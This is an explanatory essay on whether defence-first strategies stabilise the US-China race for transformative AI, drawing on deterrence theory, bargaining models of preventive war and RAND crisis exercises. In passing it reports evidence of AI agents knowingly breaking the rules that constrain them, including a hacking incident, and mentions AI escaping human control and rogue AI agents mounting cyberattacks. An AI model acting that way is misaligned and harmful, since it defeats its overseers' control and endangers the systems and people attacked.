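# Defensive and offensive strategies for transformative AI: can putting defence first stabilise the race?

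## The race, the fear of a first strike and the case for defence

A state with a defence-first strategy for transformative artificial intelligence puts surviving and blunting attacks ahead of gaining the power to disarm or dominate its rivals. Supporters of this strategy worry that if one state seems about to gain overwhelming power from AI, another may attack it, sabotage it or try to outpace it while there is still time. They argue that a state has less reason to do any of this if nobody can overpower it, so strong defences on all sides should reduce the danger. Most of the writing on the subject comes from American and British research institutes and concerns the rivalry between the United States and China. It borrows heavily from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons.

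### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI able to change economies and military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One example is a system that does most scientific and engineering work, fast enough to fit a hundred years of technical progress into ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that such a pace is likely if developers keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down. Many authors instead use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match competent humans at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. These terms overlap with transformative AI but are not equivalent to it, since an AI that was worse than people at some things could still upset the balance of power.

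A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Such a lead is very hard to gain over a rival with nuclear weapons. The leading state's AI might, for example, locate all of the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, destroy nearly all of them within an hour, and shoot down the few missiles that get away. Anything much short of that leaves the rival able to retaliate, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that any state could manage it. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, goes further and expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI.

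A first strike is the opening attack in a conflict, and it can have two motives. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be much stronger later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, to stop Iraq from acquiring a nuclear bomb. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes its rival is about to attack. Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, according to Acton (2013) in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to AI. His definition would include a cyberattack on a laboratory's models, blowing up a power line or killing researchers.

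The motives can also feed each other. A state that prepares a preventive attack gives its target a reason to pre-empt.

Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes two kinds of stability between nuclear-armed adversaries. Crisis stability means that no side gains by striking first when tension is high. Missile submarines are the standard example, because a state whose submarines would survive a surprise attack could still fire back afterwards and so does not have to fire early. Arms-race stability means that no side feels forced to build or develop weapons faster because the other does. Two states with a hundred well-hidden missiles each would have this kind of stability if neither ordered more when the other did.

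Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton thinks that worry about whether Soviet forces could survive such a strike helped lead Khrushchev to begin a large build-up of long-range weapons and to send missiles to Cuba. Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on two timescales. A government that fears a first strike may launch within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, or spend years building new weapons. His definitions count only changes that come from fear of an opponent's nuclear first strike, so he does not blame weapons for disputes with political causes.

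### The race in late 2026

The race is mainly between American and Chinese firms, which their governments support to differing degrees. Several American developers openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest note that the US government has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI contracts worth up to $200 million. A private company's lead can look like a national one from abroad. Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, found that after Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program with superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the firm's abilities to American state power.

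AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, now play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. They also see evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking the rules meant to constrain them. Their sources include an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, into how AI agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of this comes near a decisive strategic advantage, but defence planners now have a real example of a hacking incident involving AI agents.

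President Trump has summed up one American view of the AI race as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration also loosened export controls so that Nvidia could ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing.

It is even less clear that China is running the same race. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes a messy Chinese approach in which AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from AI. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first,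 then copy the result and put it to better use. A government that thinks this way has little reason to strike, but Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could change its thinking.

Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Such a rule might help in a crisis, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that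 the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### What "offensive" and "defensive" cover

People use "offensive" for at least three policies. The first is racing for dominance, which means developing AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The second is threatening sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to wreck any rival project that aims at AI dominance. The third is attacking. A state can race without intending to attack anyone. A state that threatens sabotage may only want to avoid falling behind, and its threat succeeds only if it never has to carry it out.

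"Defensive" is just as loose. It can mean protecting the AI industry by hardening data centres against missiles and software against hackers, hiding or dispersing facilities, and keeping spares. It can mean protecting society, so that power grids and hospitals keep running under cyberattack and a new pathogen does not cause a catastrophe. Or it can mean protecting the ability to retaliate. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike if it would survive the enemy's opening attack and the retaliation would be devastating. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes all three as an alternative to threats of sabotage.

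Defence can reduce a state's motive for attacking or its chances of success, depending on who is protecting what, and much of the literature moves between the two without saying so. Suppose that Beijing fears an American superintelligence. If China had submarines and command links that no AI could disable, that would address the fear directly, because China could still retaliate whatever the Americans built. Better protection for American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, and so perhaps less likely to happen, but it would leave the threat Beijing fears in place and make it harder to stop. A government that wants to avoid a first strike therefore has some interest in its rival's defences being good.

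A defensive motive doesn't make an act defensive. Mueller's strategy of protection, in Kreps and colleagues, includes striking an adversary's weapons before the adversary can use or even develop them. He acknowledges the risk of escalation, but a government could sincerely call that policy "defence".

### The argument in five premises

With those distinctions in hand, the case for putting defence first runs as follows.

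1. Fear of a rival's future power can cause a first strike.
2. Strong defence weakens that motive.
3. Governments and developers can steer AI so that defence is strong.
4. Rivals can see that it is defence.
5. The period of building it is safe.

Therefore, putting defence first stabilises the race.

Premise 1 is hard to deny because it is only a claim about what can happen. Patell and Guest stress that a strong enough *perception* of the threat could tempt a state into preventive war, so the rival need not be close to a decisive strategic advantage, or even capable of gaining one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a hint of this mechanism. It reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing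 the government's normal processes. The exercises are weak evidence about real governments, and an aggressive response need not be an attack.

Rendall and colleagues also have doubts, because both leading states have nuclear weapons and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The first reason is strong, but the existence of a diplomatic dialogue with "Super Intelligence" in its name is some evidence against the second.

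The main support for premise 2 is an analogy with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr holds that the nuclear peace lasted because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation. If defences in the age of AI gave each side the same confidence, a rival's progress would be unwelcome but not a threat to survival. The analogy fits best where a defence protects the ability to retaliate, so it fits a well-guarded data centre rather badly, for the reason given above.

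Premise 3 is the most speculative. It concerns the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Rendall and colleagues report that a number of writers recommend developing the forms of AI that favour defenders, and add that more research is needed on whether and how this can be done. The premise also assumes that someone can steer AI development, which is not obvious when several firms in two countries are each trying to get ahead.

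Premise 4 faces the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Missile defence is the classic example. Interceptors are defensive, since they can only destroy incoming missiles, but Acton describes a fear among America's potential adversaries that precise conventional weapons could destroy most of their nuclear forces on the ground, leaving the interceptors to deal with the rest. Outsiders may find it even harder to judge what a state's AI is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, describe AI's civilian and military uses as deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

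Premise 5 is easy to overlook because people would rather think about a finished defence than a half-built one. Mueller points out in the same volume that a state pays most of the cost of protection up front, and that protection with some weak points left open may be worth little, since an attacker can choose to hit those. A rival might also see the defence being built and conclude that it will soon lose its chance to attack.

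The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The premises are not independent, and most are matters of degree, so the figure only illustrates how premises that each seem likely can be unlikely to all hold. The consequences also depend on which premise is false. If premise 1 is false, there was no first strike to prevent, but better defences may still be worth having against terrorists or AI that escapes human control. If premise 4 or 5 is false, a state that puts defence first could provoke the attack it wanted to avoid.

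### Less war or less racing

The word "stabilises" in the conclusion may mean that war becomes less likely or that states stop feeling forced to develop AI faster. People who hope for one often assume they will get the other too.

The Cold War does not support that assumption. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had nuclear forces that could survive an American attack but kept building more, which surprised American analysts who had attributed the build-up to fear. Acton concludes that a secure second strike was necessary but not sufficient for the Soviet Union to stop, because governments build weapons for many other reasons. AI could also bring wealth, which is a very strong additional reason to build it. In a 2025 RAND study, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled the choice between speeding up AGI and holding back, and found that incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

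Some advocates of defence do not aim to slow the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient and by countering new AI-enabled weapons. They say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict its pace. In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster race could be safer if it is also more transparent, because states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, sees the speed itself as the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

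A credible threat to sabotage any project that got too far ahead might slow development while keeping both countries permanently close to war. A defence good enough to rule out sabotage would remove whatever restraint that threat had provided, because a government sure that nobody could sabotage its data centres would have one less reason to go slowly.

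## Why the fear of falling behind can lead to a first strike

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory, the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for it, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of its value. War is then worth 56 per cent of the territory to the first state (0.7 × 0.8) and 24 per cent to the second (0.3 × 0.8). If the second state gives up 56 per cent of the territory without a fight, the first is no worse off and the second keeps 44 per cent. Fear of a rival's future power can prevent bargains like this one, even between rational governments that want to avoid war.

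### Why a rising state's promises fail

Other bargains fail because governments hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that Japan could not correct the Russian view. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances of winning.

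AI could lead to more mistakes of this kind. It is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its forces.

Now suppose this uncertainty disappeared, and the governments of countries A and B both knew that A would be far stronger than B in five years. A could promise to go on respecting B's interests, and B would prefer that to a war now if it could rely on the promise. But in five years A would be able to take what it liked, and no court or police force could hold it to its word. This is called the commitment problem, and it might lead B's government to fight while it still had a fair chance.

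Even if A's government is sincere when it makes the promise, it can't bind its successors, and its own aims may change as its power grows. Patell and Guest think that foreign governments may expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States gets closer to dominance, because nobody in Washington has ever held that much power. A later section discusses how the United States could make promises of restraint believable.

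Better intelligence would not solve the commitment problem and could make war more likely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. Unsure how much Hitler wanted, the British made concessions that might have satisfied a less ambitious Germany. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that they faced an enemy they were unwilling to satisfy, and they fought. A government that saw its rival's AI programme clearly might likewise be reassured or find its worst fears confirmed.

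Some concessions also create commitment problems. Powell's examples include disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. Whoever gives up such an asset will be weaker in the next dispute. Advanced AI chips seem to be this kind of asset. If the United States sells them to China, it makes its rival stronger later, but withholding them gives Beijing more reason to expect decline.

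### Fear of decline and fear of surprise

The economist Thomas Schelling described a different fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder expects him to. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first, not from either man growing stronger or weaker.

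Fearon works out when that advantage is too large for peace. Let p<sub>f</sub> be the probability that state A wins if it attacks first and p<sub>s</sub> the probability that it wins if state B attacks first. Let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be what war costs each side, as a share of what they are disputing. No peaceful division can keep both states from attacking if

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

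For example, suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it all, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Each state can expect 0.65 from attacking first, so it will attack unless peace gives it at least that much. Together they would need 1.30, which is more than the prize is worth, so no peaceful division satisfies both. If war instead reduces each side's payoff by 0.25, each needs only 0.45 and a peaceful division is possible.

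The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, "safe first strike", in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which a nuclear power that attacked first could destroy its opponent's weapons and escape retaliation. Two governments with no interest in conquest might still go to war because each feared the other would strike first. AI that could find every missile submarine might create this situation if both sides had it. If only one side was about to get it, the other would mainly have reason to fear its own decline.

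Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain war both when a state fears falling behind and when it fears a surprise attack. A state that lets its opponent strike first also becomes much weaker very quickly. But the two fears work on different timescales, and some remedies help with only one of them. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. A hotline between Washington and Beijing might calm a false alarm of that kind, but it would not reassure a Chinese government that had correctly concluded it would be at America's mercy in three years. Submarines that could survive any attack would ease both fears.

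### A model with two states

A small model using the same logic as Powell's and Fearon's shows how large the shift in power has to be to lead to a first strike, and how different defences affect that risk.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One is in decline, so it would win a war today with probability q<sub>1</sub> but a war in any later period with a lower probability, q<sub>2</sub>. The winner keeps the whole prize for good. War reduces the declining state's payoff by d in every period from then on, for example through ruined cities and lost trade. The discount factor δ is how much the state values a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

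If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(q<sub>1</sub> − d)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is the whole prize. After that the rising state only needs to offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is q<sub>2</sub> − d per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(q<sub>2</sub> − d)/(1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if war is worth more than this, which simplifies to

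q<sub>1</sub> − δq<sub>2</sub> > (1 − δ)(1 + d).

The formula holds as long as q<sub>2</sub> is at least d. With δ = 0.9 and d = 0.05, its right-hand side is 0.105, and the table compares four situations against that threshold.

| Situation | q<sub>1</sub> | q<sub>2</sub> | q<sub>1</sub> − 0.9q<sub>2</sub> | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in power | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Peace |
| Sharp decline | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Attack |
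| Sharp decline, but the declining state gets a good defence | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.095 | Peace |
| Sharp decline, but the rising state can blunt an attack today | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Peace |

In the sharp decline, war is worth 4.5 to the declining state, while waiting is worth at most 1.45. The rising state would like to offer its rival enough to prevent war, but even the entire prize for one period is far too little.

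Both defences in the table prevent the war, but they leave the declining state in very different positions. If the declining state has a good defence of its own, even one that is useless for conquest, it can count on 0.40 of the prize in every later period. Peace is then worth 4.5 to it, as much as it could have expected from attacking. If the rising state has the defence instead, the declining state can expect only 1.0 from a war, so the rising state can keep the peace by conceding little more than that. The declining state still expects to lose almost everything but no longer has the means to prevent it. It would attack if it found a way to raise its chance of success today above 0.195.

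The numbers support the earlier point that protecting the weaker side's future removes its fear of falling behind, whereas protecting the leader only blocks a first strike. The leader may well prefer protecting itself, since that requires fewer concessions. But the weaker side would still have strong reason to look for new weapons, new methods of sabotage or allies.

Raising the cost of war can also prevent a first strike, though the cost has to be very high. When the cost d is greater than q<sub>2</sub>, the declining state would never choose to fight later, so the rising state can leave it with a future share of zero. The declining state then attacks if q<sub>1</sub> − d is greater than 1 − δ. With q<sub>1</sub> at 0.5, it stays at peace only once d reaches 0.4, eight times the original cost.

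Nuclear retaliation could easily be that costly, which is the main reason to doubt that the United States and China would fight over AI. However, the model sets the worst payoff for a defeated or subjugated state at zero. If a government thought subjection would be worth −0.5 per period, d would have to reach 0.85 before it preferred peace. Patell and Guest make a similar point when they write that an adversary might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its country's survival.

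The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over eight periods, by 0.05 in each, it never attacks, because the rising state can compensate it in every period. A fall of the same size in one period causes a war. This is one reason to worry about AI that speeds up its own development, since a lead that might have taken twenty years to build could appear in two.

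Compensation on the scale the model requires is hard to imagine, though. When the declining state has a good defence, the rising state must hand over 90 per cent of the prize in the first period. If its government refuses to give up more than half, the threshold falls from 0.105 to 0.055, and both defences in the table narrowly fail. The declining state would then need its later chance of winning restored to about 0.494, which is almost no decline. So the less a rising state is willing to concede, the better its rival's defences have to be.

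The cost of defence can also be a reason to fight. Powell shows that a state may decide that one war to eliminate a threat would be cheaper than paying indefinitely for the forces that deter an attack. A defence-first strategy that consumed a large part of the budget every year could create this temptation, particularly if better AI kept making last year's defences obsolete.

### Past decisions about nuclear programmes

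Governments have often had to decide whether to attack a rival before it acquired nuclear weapons, and they have chosen both ways.

The United States had the best opportunity for preventive war from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some prominent Americans favoured using the monopoly while it lasted, but President Truman did not. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week. A policy paper that President Eisenhower approved in 1954 explicitly rejected preventive war.

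The Kennedy administration took the idea more seriously for China, and in 1963 it sounded out the Soviet government about joint action against the Chinese programme. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet official asked an American counterpart how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack either. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, then negotiated a freeze on the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

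Other governments did attack. Besides the Osirak raid in 1981, Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, after President George W. Bush had declined to do so. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, largely because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and all were much weaker than the United States. The size of the expected shift in power seems to have mattered less. A Soviet bomb changed the world balance of power far more than an Iraqi one could have, yet Iraq's programme was the one attacked. These cases suggest that governments usually attack when they expect little harm in return, so the United States and China look unlikely to attack each other.

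The first of two problems with applying this record to AI is that none of these governments faced a rival that might become able to disarm it. A Soviet bomb made American cities vulnerable, but it did not enable Moscow to disarm the United States, so Truman had less to fear than a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor by bombing one building, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. A single raid on an AI project would probably achieve less, because the project can spread its work over many data centres and keep copies of its models elsewhere. But a government that would never bomb a nuclear power might be willing to try a cyberattack, which could be cheaper than an air raid and easier to deny.

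### How likely an attack over AI is

The most direct study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research institute. It examines three scenarios in which the pressure for preventive action might lead to war, and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

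The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables their analysis rests on: the shift in power a state expects, how well the available kinds of preventive action would work, what they would cost, and whether the state's leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The model above covers most of this. The expected shift is the difference between q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, the effectiveness of an attack is part of q<sub>1</sub>, and the cost is d. The model assumes the worst about the last variable, since its rising state always takes as much as its power allows.

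A leader can also face decline, which may explain the finding about monopolies. Suppose its probability of winning a war is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.5 once its rival catches up. Then q<sub>1</sub> − 0.9q<sub>2</sub> is 0.45, slightly more than the 0.41 for the state that was falling behind, and an attack by the leader is much more likely to succeed. America's restraint between 1945 and 1949 is evidence against this danger, although the United States had few bombs then and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

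A defence that protects the weaker side also helps here. If it raises the weaker state's chance of winning during the monopoly to 0.45, the leader's chance is only 0.55. The leader's figure drops to 0.10, just under the threshold, so the same defence removes both states' reasons to attack. This is a better argument for wanting a rival to be well defended than most advocates of defence have made, though a leading state would have to welcome limits on its own lead.

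Other writers think the risk is considerable. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if Chinese military planners believed the United States was on track to build superintelligence, they would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, such as a limited strike or a cyberattack on data centres, chip factories and laboratories. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and sees a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem. It calls such a war pre-emptive, but it would be preventive in the sense used here.

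Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. War can be unlikely while sabotage, which demands less of the attacker, is much more likely. A later section covers proposals for deterrence by sabotage. Estimates also depend on which dangers the rivals take into account. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game in several versions. It eventually adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that its developers fail to align with their aims. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation to stop the technology from spreading.

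The rest of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. If a government gave the first a 50 per cent chance, the second a 50 per cent chance if the first is true, and the third a 40 per cent chance if both are true, it would see a 10 per cent chance of the threat it fears.

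That would not be enough for an attack in the model with the original low cost of war. Suppose the declining state's later chance of winning will be 0.1 if its fears come true and 0.5 if they don't. It attacks only if it thinks the probability of the bad case is above about 15 per cent. Leaders with ordinary doubts would wait, but the threshold is low enough that a few impressive demonstrations of AI might push a government past it, for example by raising its estimate from 10 per cent to 20. A nuclear-armed rival makes the cost of war much higher, which raises the threshold or rules out an attack altogether.

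Persuading governments of AI's importance could therefore make an attack more likely. Burdette and Demelash think the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. As Import AI observes, this gives people who work on AI policy an uncomfortable choice about how much to tell policymakers. Keeping governments ignorant seems a poor solution, since they would probably learn of AI's importance in the middle of a crisis.

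### What officials might do in a crisis

The AGI exercises mentioned earlier belong to a RAND series called "Day After AGI". Participants play the senior officials who advise the American president. They receive reports of a crisis, discuss options and recommend a response.

Predd and colleagues ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company told them that it had passed a performance threshold which it said amounted to AGI, and asked for government support. Participants therefore faced the fear of falling behind before they learned that their own side might be ahead.

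The participants struggled to decide whether to believe either claim. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their view on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

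They often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. These are measures for racing, an option the two-state model leaves out because its declining state can only attack or accept its decline. A real government can try to stop the decline by developing AI faster, which is cheaper than war and does not require certainty that the rival is dangerous. Fear of falling behind therefore seems more likely to lead to racing than to a first strike, at least while there is time to catch up.

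We can learn little from the exercises about what Chinese leaders would do, but they help show what American officials would want to know. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a separate exercise in which participants had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Over four runs, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI that nobody controlled or someone else.

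A government that already feared China's future power might be quick to blame Beijing for such an attack and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. The participants wanted faster ways to identify the attacker, a response plan prepared in advance and more resilient infrastructure. Resilience would be particularly useful because officials can take another day to find out who attacked them if their power grid and hospitals are still working.

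## What the offence-defence balance is and how well it explains war

In the two-state model, the states stay at peace when the weaker side gets a good defence, but the model's numbers are invented, and real governments may not behave as it assumes. Political scientists have argued for about fifty years over a broader version of the same idea, offence-defence theory, which holds that wars and arms races are more common when attacking is easy. Premise 2, that strong defence weakens the motive for a first strike, depends heavily on whether this theory is true.

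### The security dilemma

In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the options for a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but the memorandum's author thought that was still better than letting Russia build alone, and so favoured building. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that the memorandum never mentions the possibility that neither country builds. Its author also took for granted that a British railway was defensive and a Russian one offensive.

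The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No police force protects states from each other, so each arms itself, and its arms frighten the others. Private citizens can usually avoid this problem, since bars on a window protect a home without threatening the neighbours. But a navy that can keep Britain's shipping lanes open can also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would enable the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but he left out the German colonies and merchant ships that the British navy could seize in any quarrel.

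The dilemma is worse for states that would lose a great deal if they trusted a rival and it took advantage of them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it was an island with a stable government. It could wait until an aggressor's aims were clear and still have time to stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might not have survived such a delay. Its foreign minister, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the governments of smaller states, such as those in Italy, in case trouble there spread. Unlike most of what Britain did to protect itself, Austria's search for safety threatened other states.

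A strong defence can therefore give a state more time to act. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly bring catastrophe. People who disagree about how fast to develop AI often disagree about whether a rival's lead would be survivable.

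However, Jervis doesn't want any one state to be invulnerable. A powerful state that nobody can hurt can exploit the others, which will arm themselves in response. He prefers states that can survive being cheated but would still suffer badly if cooperation broke down altogether.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis asks whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The answers combine into four possible worlds. The table describes what he expects from "status-quo" states (those content with what they have) in each world.

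| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence** | *World 1.* Arms races are likely, crises turn into wars, and even contented states behave like aggressors. | *World 2.* Arming still worries others, but less. Contented states can usually all be secure and can avoid arms races. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | *World 3.* States can arm without threatening anyone, and an aggressor's weapons give warning. But aggression may succeed, and defence may cost too much. | *World 4.* Contented states have no reason to race or strike first, and aggressors reveal themselves by what they build. |

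Simple arithmetic shows why these questions matter for arms races. Suppose a dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attacking forces, and state A buys $9 billion of new forces that could attack state B. B can restore its safety for $3 billion. If B's forces could also be used to attack, A needs another $1 billion to feel safe again, then B needs a third of a billion, and the race soon fades out. Now suppose it takes two dollars of defence to offset one dollar of attacking forces. B's response to the first $9 billion costs $18 billion, A's response to that costs $36 billion, and the spending keeps doubling with each response.

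If B can buy forces that are visibly useless for attack, A does not need to respond. The race then stops after B's purchase, even if defence is expensive. This is why Jervis thinks the security dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell offensive from defensive forces, while a defensive advantage only eases it. But B may not want to spend $18 billion on defence when it could threaten A for much less, so world 3 can turn into something like world 1.

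Jervis thinks most of history has been closest to world 2, because fortifications and obstacles usually favour the defender, but the armies behind them can also advance. Nuclear forces could produce any of the four worlds. If both sides relied on vulnerable missiles with several warheads each, one missile could destroy several of the enemy's on the ground, and each side would be strongly tempted to fire first. If both relied on submarines that nobody could find, they would be in world 4. Better methods of hunting submarines would move them to world 3.

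Jervis compares Europe before the First World War to world 1 because of what its leaders believed, but he thinks it would have been in world 4 if they had understood their own technology. The second claim seems to conflict with his remark elsewhere in the article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of that period. It also raises the question of whether a defensive advantage helps when governments don't know they have it.

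### Measuring the balance

By Jervis's definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. But he admits that this covers two separate questions. One is whether a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defence, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether, with the forces a state already has, it is better to strike first or wait, which mainly affects crises. The answers can differ if, for instance, two states have expensive missiles that can be destroyed cheaply on the ground, so that neither wants to buy many but both want to fire first.

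The political scientist Jack Levy went further in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), concluding that the concept was too vague to be useful. Writers had used the term for the ease of conquering territory, the relative cost of weapons, the advantage of striking first and several other things, so a claim that was plausible on one definition could be implausible on another.

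In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond to this criticism with a narrower definition. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $20 billion guarding a border and an attacker would need $60 billion to get through, the ratio is 3. A new weapon that halves the attacker's costs would lower it to 1.5.

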